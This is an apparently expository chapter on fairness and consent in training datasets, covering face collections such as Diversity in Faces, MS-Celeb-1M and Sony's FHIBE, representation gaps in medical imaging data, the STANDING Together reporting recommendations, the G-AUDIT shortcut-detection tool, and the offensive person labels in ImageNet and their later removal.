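IBM also responded to the audit by building a dataset for other researchers. To measure whether training data fairly represents the world's faces, Merler, Ratha and colleagues released *Diversity in Faces* (2019), a set of annotations for one million publicly available photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), IBM produced most of the labels automatically, including skull and face measurements, and used both software and human workers to infer age and gender.

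Nobody had asked the people in the photographs for permission. The Flickr users had chosen Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse a picture. The organisation behind those licences says copyright law requires no further permission to train AI on it. But copyright usually belongs to the photographer, who may not be the person pictured, and someone who shares a holiday photograph has not agreed to have their face measured. NBC News reported on the collection, and in 2019 people found they could no longer access it.

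Inclusion and consent conflict here. IBM's researchers had identified a real problem, and a very large sample helps include people whom smaller datasets miss. But the cheapest way to get such a sample was to collect pictures without asking the people in them, so the attempt to represent more people fairly also exposed more of them to a technology they had not agreed to.

Other face datasets were withdrawn around the same time. Undark's *Limits to Growth* reports about a dozen withdrawals after researchers, activists and journalists exposed problems. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of ten million photographs that included many people who were not celebrities. Duke University researchers withdrew their campus footage, DukeMTMC. Companies that supplied technology for China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, had cited the Duke dataset in their research.

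### Why withdrawn datasets stayed in use

For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) collected papers citing MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets and models derived from them, and checked a sample of 946 to see which had actually used the data.

In the sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. The researchers had sampled a fifth of the papers they collected on these two datasets, which suggests totals of about 365 and 270. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could not find every derivative. Some of the papers may describe work that began before the datasets were withdrawn, so their authors may not have knowingly used withdrawn data.

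The original MS-Celeb-1M was still easy to find on file-sharing and archive sites, and cropped or cleaned versions of both datasets were also available. Peng and colleagues found 20 software repositories offering models already trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which developers could build on without downloading any photographs.

The owners had also failed to explain clearly why they removed the datasets. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave nobody a reason to stop using it. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but not through an official channel. When the data was removed, the licence terms also disappeared from both websites. MS-Celeb-1M's terms had allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of 21 repositories with models trained on it passed on that restriction.

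The problem may have shrunk since then. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the earlier 21. But the two teams searched in different ways, so the figures don't reliably measure any decline.

Peng and colleagues recommend that creators keep a dataset's documentation online after removing the data, state clearly that people should stop using it, and specify whether licence terms also apply to models trained on the data. They want conferences to make authors check whether the datasets they use have been withdrawn. Documentation can lead to fairer outcomes only if someone reads the warning and acts on it, and these measures would help with both. They would also mean more work for dataset creators, who already get little credit.

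*Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that withdrawing a dataset is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems and makes the dataset harder for critics to study. The best compromise is probably to keep a public record of what was in the dataset and give approved researchers limited access, although the people pictured may reasonably object even to that.

### Representation and surveillance

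Better representation can also serve surveillance. When police use face recognition to track a minority, as they do with Uyghurs in China, reducing errors by adding that minority's faces to the training data may help the police more than the people they track.

*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) studied a model trained on a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M, which a group at Imperial College London had offered for a competition after Microsoft withdrew the original. Undark reports that the software was modestly better at recognising people who were in its training data.

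Buolamwini accepts much of this objection. She writes on the project page that authoritarian governments, personal enemies and marketers could abuse even flawless facial analysis. But she replies that unreliable systems are already in use, and that their errors can bring innocent people under suspicion. In the United States, African Americans are more likely than others to be stopped by police and subjected to a face recognition search. Buolamwini therefore argues that police should not use a system unless someone has publicly audited its accuracy for each group, and that citizens should decide whether their town uses the technology.

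The reply is convincing for test data. A benchmark that includes darker-skinned women can reveal that a product is unfit for use without supplying the faces to improve it. Campaigners used the *Gender Shades* results to argue for limits on police use of face recognition. In June 2020, during protests for racial equality, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to police.

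The reply is weaker for training data, where more faces directly improve the system. Evidence of unequal errors also stops being a good reason to restrict a product once the company has fixed them. People who oppose surveillance of whole populations need arguments, such as privacy and freedom of assembly, that would still apply to a perfectly accurate system.

### Sony's consent-based benchmark

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tried to combine inclusion with consent. Sony AI built their dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Facebook had already asked permission from the paid participants in Casual Conversations, a video dataset it released in 2021, but all of that footage came from North America.

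Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony chose four data companies, which recruited online workers. Participants had to be adults and answer two out of three multiple-choice questions correctly to show that they understood English. They then submitted old or new photographs of themselves, taken with a digital device released in 2011 or later.

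The consent form covered public release of the images and of sensitive personal information. Recruitment messages warned people of risks such as deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or videos. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. When someone withdraws, Sony tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version, but this does not affect software or research that others have already produced with the images. Sony required pay of at least the local minimum wage, and median pay for people who submitted photographs was 12 times that minimum.

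FHIBE's participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, whereas in *Gender Shades* other people had made these judgments. Self-description is better evidence of how people identify, although Sony could not check most of the answers. For visible features such as hair colour, reviewers could add a second answer if they thought the first was wrong. FHIBE also links each label to its annotator through an anonymous number, and gives the annotator's age, pronouns and ancestry if they agreed to share them. This fills one of the gaps in the standard datasheet.

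Consent shaped who ended up in the dataset. Sony excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four American states, including Illinois, where the law requires express permission to collect biometric data. The English test excluded many others. Africa supplied 44.7% of the images and Europe 4.4%, an unusual balance for a face dataset, but the world's poorest countries supplied only 0.3%. Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers of people in each of 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but got too few older people and too few people with lighter skin.

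Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test models for eight specialised tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two photographs show the same person. They also tested general-purpose models that answer questions about images. They confirmed several known biases and found two that they believe nobody had documented before: specialised models performed worse on older people, and general-purpose models made strongly stereotyped associations based on pronouns and ancestry.

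The shortage of older participants makes the first of these results less precise, and comparisons between smaller groups are even less reliable. When Xiang and colleagues divide people by age group, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone, they get 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. A few unusual photographs could easily account for a difference between two such groups.

Cost is another limit. Collecting FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, or $30 each. At that price, a million photographs, as in Diversity in Faces, would cost about $30 million. Sony also spent about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, in addition to the work of 25 staff. These costs are manageable for a benchmark, but most teams could not afford to collect training data this way, so a developer who finds a bias with FHIBE may still turn to photographs collected without permission.

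FHIBE's licence forbids training ordinary models on the images, which partly answers the surveillance objection. But it also forbids using them to evaluate law enforcement tools or software that sorts people by gender or race. An auditor therefore could not use FHIBE to repeat *Gender Shades* or to run the checks that Buolamwini wants done before police use a system.

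## Which patients medical datasets represent

Most medical datasets are built from records that hospitals made while treating people, so anyone who never reached one of those hospitals is missing before researchers make any choices. Sony, by contrast, could choose whom to recruit for its face benchmark.

### How a patient goes missing

In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) describe several ways people are left out of health datasets. People in poverty may not be able to afford the journey to an appointment. Data from large city hospitals can leave out people in remote areas, and some countries lack the money or infrastructure to assemble datasets. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 collections of MRI scans, none of which came from a low- or middle-income country.

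Consent requirements also affect who is included, because they leave out people who refuse or can't be contacted. Researchers can sometimes use old images without consent by anonymising them, but Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* that this may mean excluding pictures of faces or recognisable tattoos.

Other patients are in the data but hard to identify by demographic group. Staff may have entered their ethnicity as "unknown", or the dataset's makers may have merged small groups into "other". In *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images*, the X-ray files for most patients from one institution did not give their sex or age.

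Modest losses at each stage add up. Suppose two ethnic groups each include 1,000 people with the same disease.

| People who | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| See a doctor | 900 | 600 |
| Attend a hospital that shares its data | 600 | 200 |
| Also consent | 540 | 160 |
| Also have their ethnicity on record | 486 | 80 |

The dataset contains 700 people, and 23% of them belong to group B, although that group makes up half of the patient population. Its demographic table would list 486 people from group A, 80 from group B and 134 unknown, so a reader who ignored the unknowns would calculate group B's share as 14%. Better record-keeping would correct that figure to 23%, but it would not add any patients to the dataset.

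### Skin cancer images without a skin type

Wen and colleagues looked for every public image dataset that developers could use to build skin cancer software. They found 21 that anyone could easily download, with 106,950 images in all. About three-quarters of the images came with the patient's age and sex. Only 2.1% came with a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, and 1.3% with an ethnicity.

One more dataset gave skin type for the collection as a whole, bringing the total with skin type information to 2,436 images. Ten of these showed type V skin and one showed type VI, the two darkest types. Even if a program classified all 11 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate on these skin types would run from zero to about 28%. None of the images with information on ethnicity came from people with an African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background.

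The other images may include more dark skin, but probably not much, given where they came from. Of the 14 datasets that named a country, 11 came entirely from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa.

The labels also vary in quality. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed the diagnosis for 69% of the cancer images, but for only 20% of all images. Doctors have less reason to remove a mole that looks harmless, so many "benign" labels are based on someone's judgement rather than a tissue test. Only seven of the 21 datasets reported that patients had consented.

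The review dates from 2021, so it does not cover newer collections. Poor reporting also occurs outside skin cancer research. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* examined about 390 studies of clinical AI and found that 84% gave no breakdown by ethnicity and 31% gave none by gender. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* examined eye disease studies from 2020 to 2023 in highly cited journals and found that 59% reported sex or gender and 36% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

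### Changing the sex ratio in chest X-rays

A shortage of one group in a dataset does not prove that software trained on it will serve that group worse. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by training the same kind of model on different mixtures of men and women.

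Larrazabal and colleagues used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with labels for 14 conditions such as pneumonia and hernia. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each model's training set. The researchers kept the amount of data fixed and gave the male and female sets equal numbers of cases of each disease, so that neither could explain a difference in performance. They then tested each model on men and women separately, and repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the data.

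They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Women in training data | Effect on women | Effect on men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Lower AUC than with female-only training | No significant difference from balanced training |
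| 25% | Significantly lower average AUC than with balanced training | Not the minority |
| 50% | Baseline | Baseline |
| 75% | Not the minority | Significantly lower average AUC than with balanced training |
| 100% | No significant difference from balanced training | Lower AUC than with male-only training |

Balancing the data therefore improved performance for whichever sex was scarce without significantly reducing it for the other. The pattern also appeared with two other model designs and in a second large X-ray collection, CheXpert. The 20 repeats drew on the same patients, so they are weaker evidence than 20 separate studies, but the agreement between the two collections is reassuring.

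The experiment provides less evidence about the imbalances in real X-ray collections. Women accounted for 43.5% of the NIH images and about 40% of CheXpert, but Larrazabal and colleagues tested no share of women between 25% and 50%. Later experiments by Ceccon and colleagues suggest that imbalance has a limited effect, since removing every woman from the NIH training data did less harm than flipping a fifth of women's favourable labels.

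Performance gaps do not always favour the groups that medical researchers have studied most. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports that software recognised the disease better in women, although researchers long studied mostly male patients.

Balancing the number of patients from each group cannot correct biased labels. Alderman and colleagues cite a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that helped decide which patients should receive extra care. The software's developers had used past spending as a proxy for medical need. The health system had spent too little on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. The remedy was to change what the software predicted.

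Measurements can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, give readings that are too high for some people with darker skin. A dataset with equal numbers of patients with light and dark skin could still make those with dark skin look healthier than they are.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

Alderman and colleagues set out to agree on what people should report about health data. Their project, STANDING Together, began in December 2021 and was led from Birmingham, England. Its members included patients, doctors, computer scientists, regulators, journal editors and Google employees. The project was originally funded to work on racial and ethnic bias, but the group widened its scope because the characteristics that matter differ between countries. Caste, for example, affects health in some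 places but not others.

The group drafted 30 recommendations from a review of existing guidance and a survey. It then used the Delphi method, in which experts vote in several rounds on proposals that are revised between rounds. Online, 194 people voted in the first round, 106 in the second and 71 in a third, which dealt with one late addition. An item would be dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item was dropped.

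In June 2023, 26 people met for two days to discuss and amend every item. At this stage an item needed 70% of the votes to be kept, and the group had to reopen the discussion if 10% or more abstained. They removed three items and added one, which left 29. Eighteen are for people who make datasets, and 11 are for people who use them to develop or test medical AI. The main duties of the two groups correspond fairly closely.

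| Subject | Dataset makers report | Dataset users report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why they made the dataset, who paid and which uses to avoid | How its purpose differs from that of their product |
| People included | Which groups are present, who recorded their characteristics and how many are "unknown" | Whether the data represents the patients their product is for |
| People at risk | Which groups already tend to have worse health for social reasons | How well the product works for each such group, with the uncertainty |
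| Missing people and data | Whom the collection left out, what is missing and why | What these gaps mean for the product |
| Labels | Who chose them, how they were produced and whether they are proxies | Whether characteristics such as race served as a feature, proxy or label |
| Remaining risks | Any earlier assessment of bias or social impact | How they will monitor and reduce the risks |

The item on labels addresses bias among annotators, which no question in the general datasheet specifically covers. Under STANDING Together, the makers of a dataset that used spending as a proxy for need would have to identify that label as a likely source of bias. Users also have to name the groups at risk before testing, which makes it harder to report only favorable comparisons.

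A team that cannot meet a recommendation may explain why instead. This makes honesty easier, and Alderman and colleagues want readers to treat an admitted limitation as a strength. But a hospital could then follow the recommendations by stating that it has no data on ethnicity, and its next dataset might be no better. Teams sometimes have a good reason to withhold information. Where homosexuality is a crime, publishing patients' sexual orientation could endanger them, so a team may give only totals, although users then cannot test their software on each group.

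The long consultation shows that people from many professions found the items reasonable, but it is weaker evidence that the items work. The rule for online votes made it difficult to exclude items, and Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired voters may have accepted most proposals. They also report reaching 58 countries, but that count includes people who only opened the draft on the website, and the voters came from 25 countries.

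### Little use of documentation made for health

STANDING Together specifies what to report but doesn't prescribe a format. Google researchers had already adapted the datasheet for health in 2022 as the Healthsheet, which has 83 questions, including which patients were eligible for a study and which languages staff used with them. *Datasheets for Healthcare AI* proposes a form with 55 fields, in a format that software can check, but its designers tried it only on invented datasets.

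Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, divided the STANDING Together recommendations for dataset makers into 51 pieces of information and checked how many each of five documentation formats covered. The Healthsheet covered the most, 29, and Google's Data Card covered 16. Thirteen appeared in none of the five, including bias that labelling might introduce and any attempts to reduce bias.

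They also searched for completed documents and found them for 254 datasets. Only 18 of the documents described health data: 11 datasheets, four nutrition labels, two Healthsheets and one Data Card. The search would have missed documents that companies keep private, but 18 is still very few for such a large field.

One reason is that dataset makers do the work of documentation, which mostly benefits users. Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people and over two months to complete a Healthsheet for their diabetes dataset. In their survey of 29 people who make or use health data, users rated the formats useful or very useful in 37 of 45 assessments.

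Heinke and colleagues finished their main searches in September 2024, three months before the final STANDING Together recommendations appeared, so these figures do not measure compliance with the recommendations. Repeating the search would show whether anything has changed.

Official support has so far been limited. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, report that the British and Australian medical device regulators and the UK's Medical Research Council have acknowledged the recommendations. Laws, who helped write them, describes them as best-practice guidance that lacks practical tools. Nobody appears to have tested whether following them makes medical software fairer.

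### What G-AUDIT detects that a demographic table cannot

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, developed G-AUDIT to look for problems that a dataset's makers have not noticed. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported in July 2026 that a journal had published the method.

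The tool looks for shortcuts, which are irrelevant clues that happen to accompany a diagnosis in the training data. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often placed a ruler beside a growth to track its size. A model could learn to associate rulers with cancer and then fail on a patient's smartphone photograph, which has no ruler.

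G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as sex or camera type, two scores. The first is utility, or how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 skin images, half of them cancers, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. A ruler appears in 400 of the cancer images and 100 of the others. Without other information, the uncertainty about whether an image shows cancer is 1 bit, as in a coin toss. Among images with a ruler, 80% show cancer, and among those without one, 20% do. In both groups the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so the ruler's utility, meaning the reduction in uncertainty, is 0.28 bits. The utility of sex is zero. A demographic table would show a balance of men and women but not the association between rulers and cancer.

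The other score is detectability. An attribute can mislead a model only if it leaves some trace in the data, so Drenkow and colleagues train a separate model to guess each attribute from the images alone and measure how much the guesses reveal about it. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

They applied this to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with these results:

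| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height and width can be proxies for the camera or clinic it came from, though they are unrelated to cancer. Drenkow and colleagues resized every image to the same dimensions before the test, and a model could still infer the original size. A table of patients' ages and sexes would not show that the images carry this information.

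They also estimated how much harm such a clue could do, since the utility scores are small. They added an artificial mark to the images, made it about as informative as the real attributes, and trained a model. When they reversed the connection between mark and diagnosis in the test images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was completely visible and the connection between a real clue and a diagnosis seldom reverses so completely.

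In medical notes, G-AUDIT examined labels marking language that stigmatises patients. For two of three kinds of language, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. That does not rule out unequal treatment, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A model might therefore learn from what staff chose to measure as well as from the patient's condition.

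Some evidence suggests that the scores predict how models behave. An earlier version of the tool, described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified almost invisible artefacts in a comparison with hundreds of trained models. But an expert still has to interpret the results, because a legitimate medical sign may also score highly. The tool also cannot test an attribute that nobody recorded. It would miss the rulers unless someone had noted which images contained one, or the rulers correlated with a recorded attribute, such as the clinic.

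Skin colour had a utility of zero, which means that it revealed almost nothing about which images showed cancer and so was an unlikely shortcut. A model could still work less well on some skin colours than on others. If a dataset had only 11 images of dark skin among thousands, skin colour would also have a utility close to zero, but a model might have learned almost nothing about how cancer looks on dark skin. A demographic table would reveal that shortage if someone had recorded the patients' skin type.

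## How ImageNet labelled people

Many of the labels for people in ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, made no sense. Counting patients by age or skin type can show who is missing from a medical dataset, but counting is little help with this kind of fault. ImageNet became famous through a yearly competition that used 1,000 of its categories. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numbers, and cut the best error rate from about 25% to 16%. Most of the field then took up the same approach. Researchers paid much less attention to the rest of ImageNet's 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which described people.

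### From a dictionary to photographs

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) explain in *ImageNet* how they built the collection:

1. They took the categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal.
2. They sent each group of synonyms to several image search engines, sometimes adding a broader word, so that "whippet" also became "whippet dog". They repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate pictures per category on average, but only about one search result in ten was right.
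3. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the candidates. A worker saw a category's definition and a set of pictures, and selected the ones that matched.

Several workers checked each picture, and harder categories needed more votes. For every category, at least ten workers first voted on a sample of pictures. The team used these votes to estimate how reliable later votes would be. One "yes" vote gave 85% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 69% that it showed a Burmese cat. Two "yes" votes raised these figures to 97% and 83%. Voting continued until the confidence passed a set threshold.

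When other people checked pictures from 80 categories in the first version of ImageNet, 99.7% of the labels were correct. All 80 categories were mammals or vehicles. None of that version's 12 branches covered people, and the team applied its method to people only later.

### How bad labels got through

Two of ImageNet's creators, Jia Deng and Fei-Fei Li, later investigated with three colleagues what had gone wrong with the labels for people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that each of the three steps contributed to the problem.

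Insults belong in a dictionary because people use them, but they should not be used to label photographs of strangers. In 2009 the ImageNet team removed any WordNet entry whose definition contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur". Many insults remained because their definitions had no such warning.

Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and they favoured the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian" returned mainly pictures of people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The label is harmless, but a program trained on those pictures would learn to recognise the costume.

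The workers decided whether a picture matched a word. They were not asked to judge whether the word was insulting, or whether a photograph could show what it described. People also tend to answer "yes" to such questions, especially when a picture fits a stereotype.

Voting was a weaker safeguard than it seems, because there were so many candidate pictures. Suppose nobody can tell a philanthropist by sight, and each worker says "yes" to 30% of the pictures at random. The chance that a picture gets five "yes" votes in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so about 24 of 10,000 candidates would still be labelled "philanthropist". Real workers share stereotypes, so they would agree more often and let more pictures through.

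### Excavating AI and its critics

The media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen brought these labels to public attention in *Excavating AI* (2019). They examined ImageNet at three levels: the hierarchy, the categories and the individual pictures. The hierarchy offered only male and female adult bodies, and placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which came under "sensualist". The categories included "debtor", "failure" and "kleptomaniac", and separated assistant professors from associate professors, a difference that isn't visible in a person's face. Among the pictures, a child in sunglasses was labelled a "loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labelled a "snob".

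Crawford and Paglen object both to the insulting labels and to three assumptions they think a dataset like this depends on: that a category such as "loser" is real and fixed, that its members share an essence, and that this essence is visible. They compare this reasoning with physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They think deleting the offensive words would not be enough, because somebody would still be deciding what pictures of other people mean, and nobody can do that from a neutral position.

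Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Anyone could upload a photograph and see how the model labelled the person in it, often with an insult. On the project's page, *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls classifying people in this way "unscientific at best". The app vividly showed what the dataset contained, but it is poor evidence about products in use because, as Crawford and Paglen acknowledge, researchers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects. Their essay also relies on striking examples and does not estimate how common they were.

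The sharpest reply came from Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*. Lyons helped to make JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions, which Crawford and Paglen had used to explain what a training set is. They wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumed a fixed link between a woman's expression and her feelings. Lyons answers that the team took the photographs in 1996 to test a model of how people perceive expressions, always described the expressions as posed, and trained no algorithm on them. Computer scientists adopted JAFFE as a training set later. Lyons also faults the essay for treating photographs taken in a laboratory, with consent, like pictures collected in bulk from the internet.

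The more serious charge is about consent. Crawford and Paglen exhibited faces from JAFFE and other collections in Milan and Paris without asking the people pictured, although JAFFE's terms allowed only non-commercial scientific research. Photographs of the exhibits by visitors and the press spread online, and Getty Images offered for sale one that clearly showed a JAFFE volunteer's face. Crawford had said that people who recognised themselves could ask to be removed. Lyons replies that consent is meaningless unless it is given beforehand.

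Lyons is persuasive on both points, and the second is embarrassing for critics who had condemned the use of people's pictures without permission. Lyons complains in a later paper, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), that the essay was reprinted almost unchanged, including in the journal *AI & Society*. But little of this affects the case against ImageNet, whose person labels Lyons also calls "bizarre and demeaning".

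### What a genealogy finds

Crawford and Paglen were wrong about JAFFE because they could not tell from its pictures and labels why it was made. A history of a dataset can explain its purpose. Denton, Hanna and colleagues wrote one for ImageNet in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), following a plan they had outlined in *Bringing the People Back In* (2020).

Denton and colleagues borrowed the term "genealogy" from the philosopher Michel Foucault. It means tracing the circumstances in which a practice arose and changed, and the power it gave some people over others, whether or not anyone intended this. Crawford and Paglen had called their method archaeology, and used it to uncover assumptions in the finished dataset. Denton and colleagues also wanted to know about the material conditions behind it, such as funding, the demands of academic publishing and the new supply of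 online labour. They found three recurring themes in 15 sources, including papers, slides, recorded talks and journalism. Ten of the sources came from ImageNet's creators or reported on them, and five were later works by others.

Computer vision researchers had worked with small collections, partly because few digital pictures were available. After the 2012 ImageNet competition they came to see ever larger datasets as essential, and other fields built their own "ImageNets" of music and three-dimensional shapes. Denton and colleagues think this habit of accumulating data also limits how researchers respond to unfairness. If the remedy is always more data, only the companies that already hold the most can provide it.

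Another theme is how computer scientists came to treat meaning as something a machine could extract. Li had the idea for ImageNet after a linguist told her about an abandoned project to find one picture for every concept in WordNet. In her talks, she cited an experiment in which people could describe a picture after seeing it for a fraction of a second, and she presented this as a universal human ability. Denton and colleagues reply that people may share the ability to see but still disagree about what to call the things they see.

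The abandoned project helps explain the labels. An illustrator for a picture dictionary starts with a word, such as "snob", and can use any drawing that suits it, but a recognition program has to decide which word fits a real person in a photograph.

ImageNet depended on invisible labour. Deng calculated that undergraduates would need 19 years to label everything, and the team judged that software would not be accurate enough, so it recruited about 49,000 workers from 167 countries through Mechanical Turk. The creators called these workers heroes but did not publish their pay or say who they were. A slide from 2010 showed a cartoon of a chained prisoner beside a question about whether the team was "exploiting chained prisoners". The team's defence was that most of the workers did these tasks on top of a full-time job.

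Counting images by group could not have revealed any of this. The category "loser" would have passed such a check if it had contained equal numbers of men and women of every skin colour. A genealogist asks why the category was there at all. In this case, it came from a dictionary that ImageNet was planned to illustrate, and the workers' task gave them no way to object to it. A genealogist also looks at the options the creators rejected, which leave no trace in the finished data.

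The genealogy depends on how Denton and colleagues interpreted texts they had selected, none of them by the workers, who left almost no record. Some of the interpretation goes too far. They write that ImageNet rests on the idea that everyone recognises images in the same way, but Deng and colleagues reported that workers disagreed, and measured how much. Deng and colleagues then collected votes until one answer won, which supports the narrower claim that they treated disagreement as error. They may also have hired crowd workers only to save money and time, rather than because of any theory of vision. A genealogy also cannot measure how much any of these choices changed the labels.

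Denton and colleagues praise ImageNet's creators for the openness that made this history possible. But the categories had been public for years before they caused a scandal, so publishing them had little effect until somebody examined them.

### Removing 2,674 categories

According to Yang and colleagues, work to repair ImageNet began in September 2018, and the team disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. *Excavating AI* appeared in September 2019, two days after the team announced its plans. The project therefore began before the publicity, though the publicity may have affected the timing of the announcement.

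Twelve graduate students from four countries first read the definitions of all the person categories. They were told to flag any category they could think of a reason to leave out. They marked a category as "offensive" if the word was an insult in any context, and as "sensitive" if it could offend when misapplied, as terms for religion or sexual orientation can. They judged 438 categories offensive and 1,155 sensitive. The sensitive categories included "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist".

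That left 1,239 categories. Crowd workers rated how easily each one called up a mental picture, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and the team kept those that averaged at least 4. It kept "rock star", which scored 4.86, and removed "bookworm", which scored 3.77.

| Decision | Categories | Images | Images per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | 377 |
| Safe but not visual | 1,081 | 443,547 | 410 |
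| Kept | 158 | 133,697 | 846 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 | 416 |

The categories that were safe but not visual had about half as many pictures each as those the team kept. This suggests that the original voting reduced the number of pictures in such categories but did not exclude the categories altogether.

The official download changed in March 2021. ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 categories, but the dataset's totals fell by 2,674, which is the number used in the table.

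The team also wanted to balance the pictures that remained. Crowd workers judged the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 pictures from 139 categories. Women were underrepresented overall, and on average only 6.2% of a category's skin colour labels were "dark". The exceptions mostly followed stereotypes, such as "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). The figure for "first lady" was 51.9%, because most of the pictures showed Michelle Obama.

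Yang and colleagues planned an online tool that would balance a category by deleting pictures of the larger groups. Users would choose the target, such as equal numbers of men and women. The tool would also discard a tenth of the smallest group, so that nobody could work out how the workers had classified a particular person. This method can delete most of a category's pictures. A category with 1,000 pictures, 62 of them showing someone with dark skin, would keep about 56 for each of the three skin colours, or 168 in all.

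The ImageNet team decided not to publish the judgments about individual pictures, since a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could cause distress. This protects the people pictured, but it also means outsiders can't use the judgments to compare a model's error rates between groups, the kind of comparison *Gender Shades* made. ImageNet's 2021 announcement does not mention the balancing tool.

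### Whether the repair answers the critics

Crawford and Paglen told The Art Newspaper (2019) that they welcomed the removals as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, which Crawford later wrote with a computer scientist (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024), traced nine versions of the dataset and examined what remained after the removals.

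They found that 25,593 pictures from the old dataset's deleted categories remained under other labels, because many pictures had more than one. Some of the changes were harmless, such as from "songstress" to "singer", but others were worse, such as from "cover girl" to "G-string". The category "sleeper" included people photographed while asleep on trains, who almost certainly had not agreed to it.

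The test for visual categories also measured the wrong thing, because a word can call up a vivid picture without naming something one can recognise in a stranger. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other woman or girl. Yang and colleagues noticed this. They also trained a model to tell 143 of the safe categories apart, and its accuracy was 63.8% for those rated visual and 53.0% for the rest. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only 0.23. The model did very well on "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) because many of the pictures showed ancient objects.

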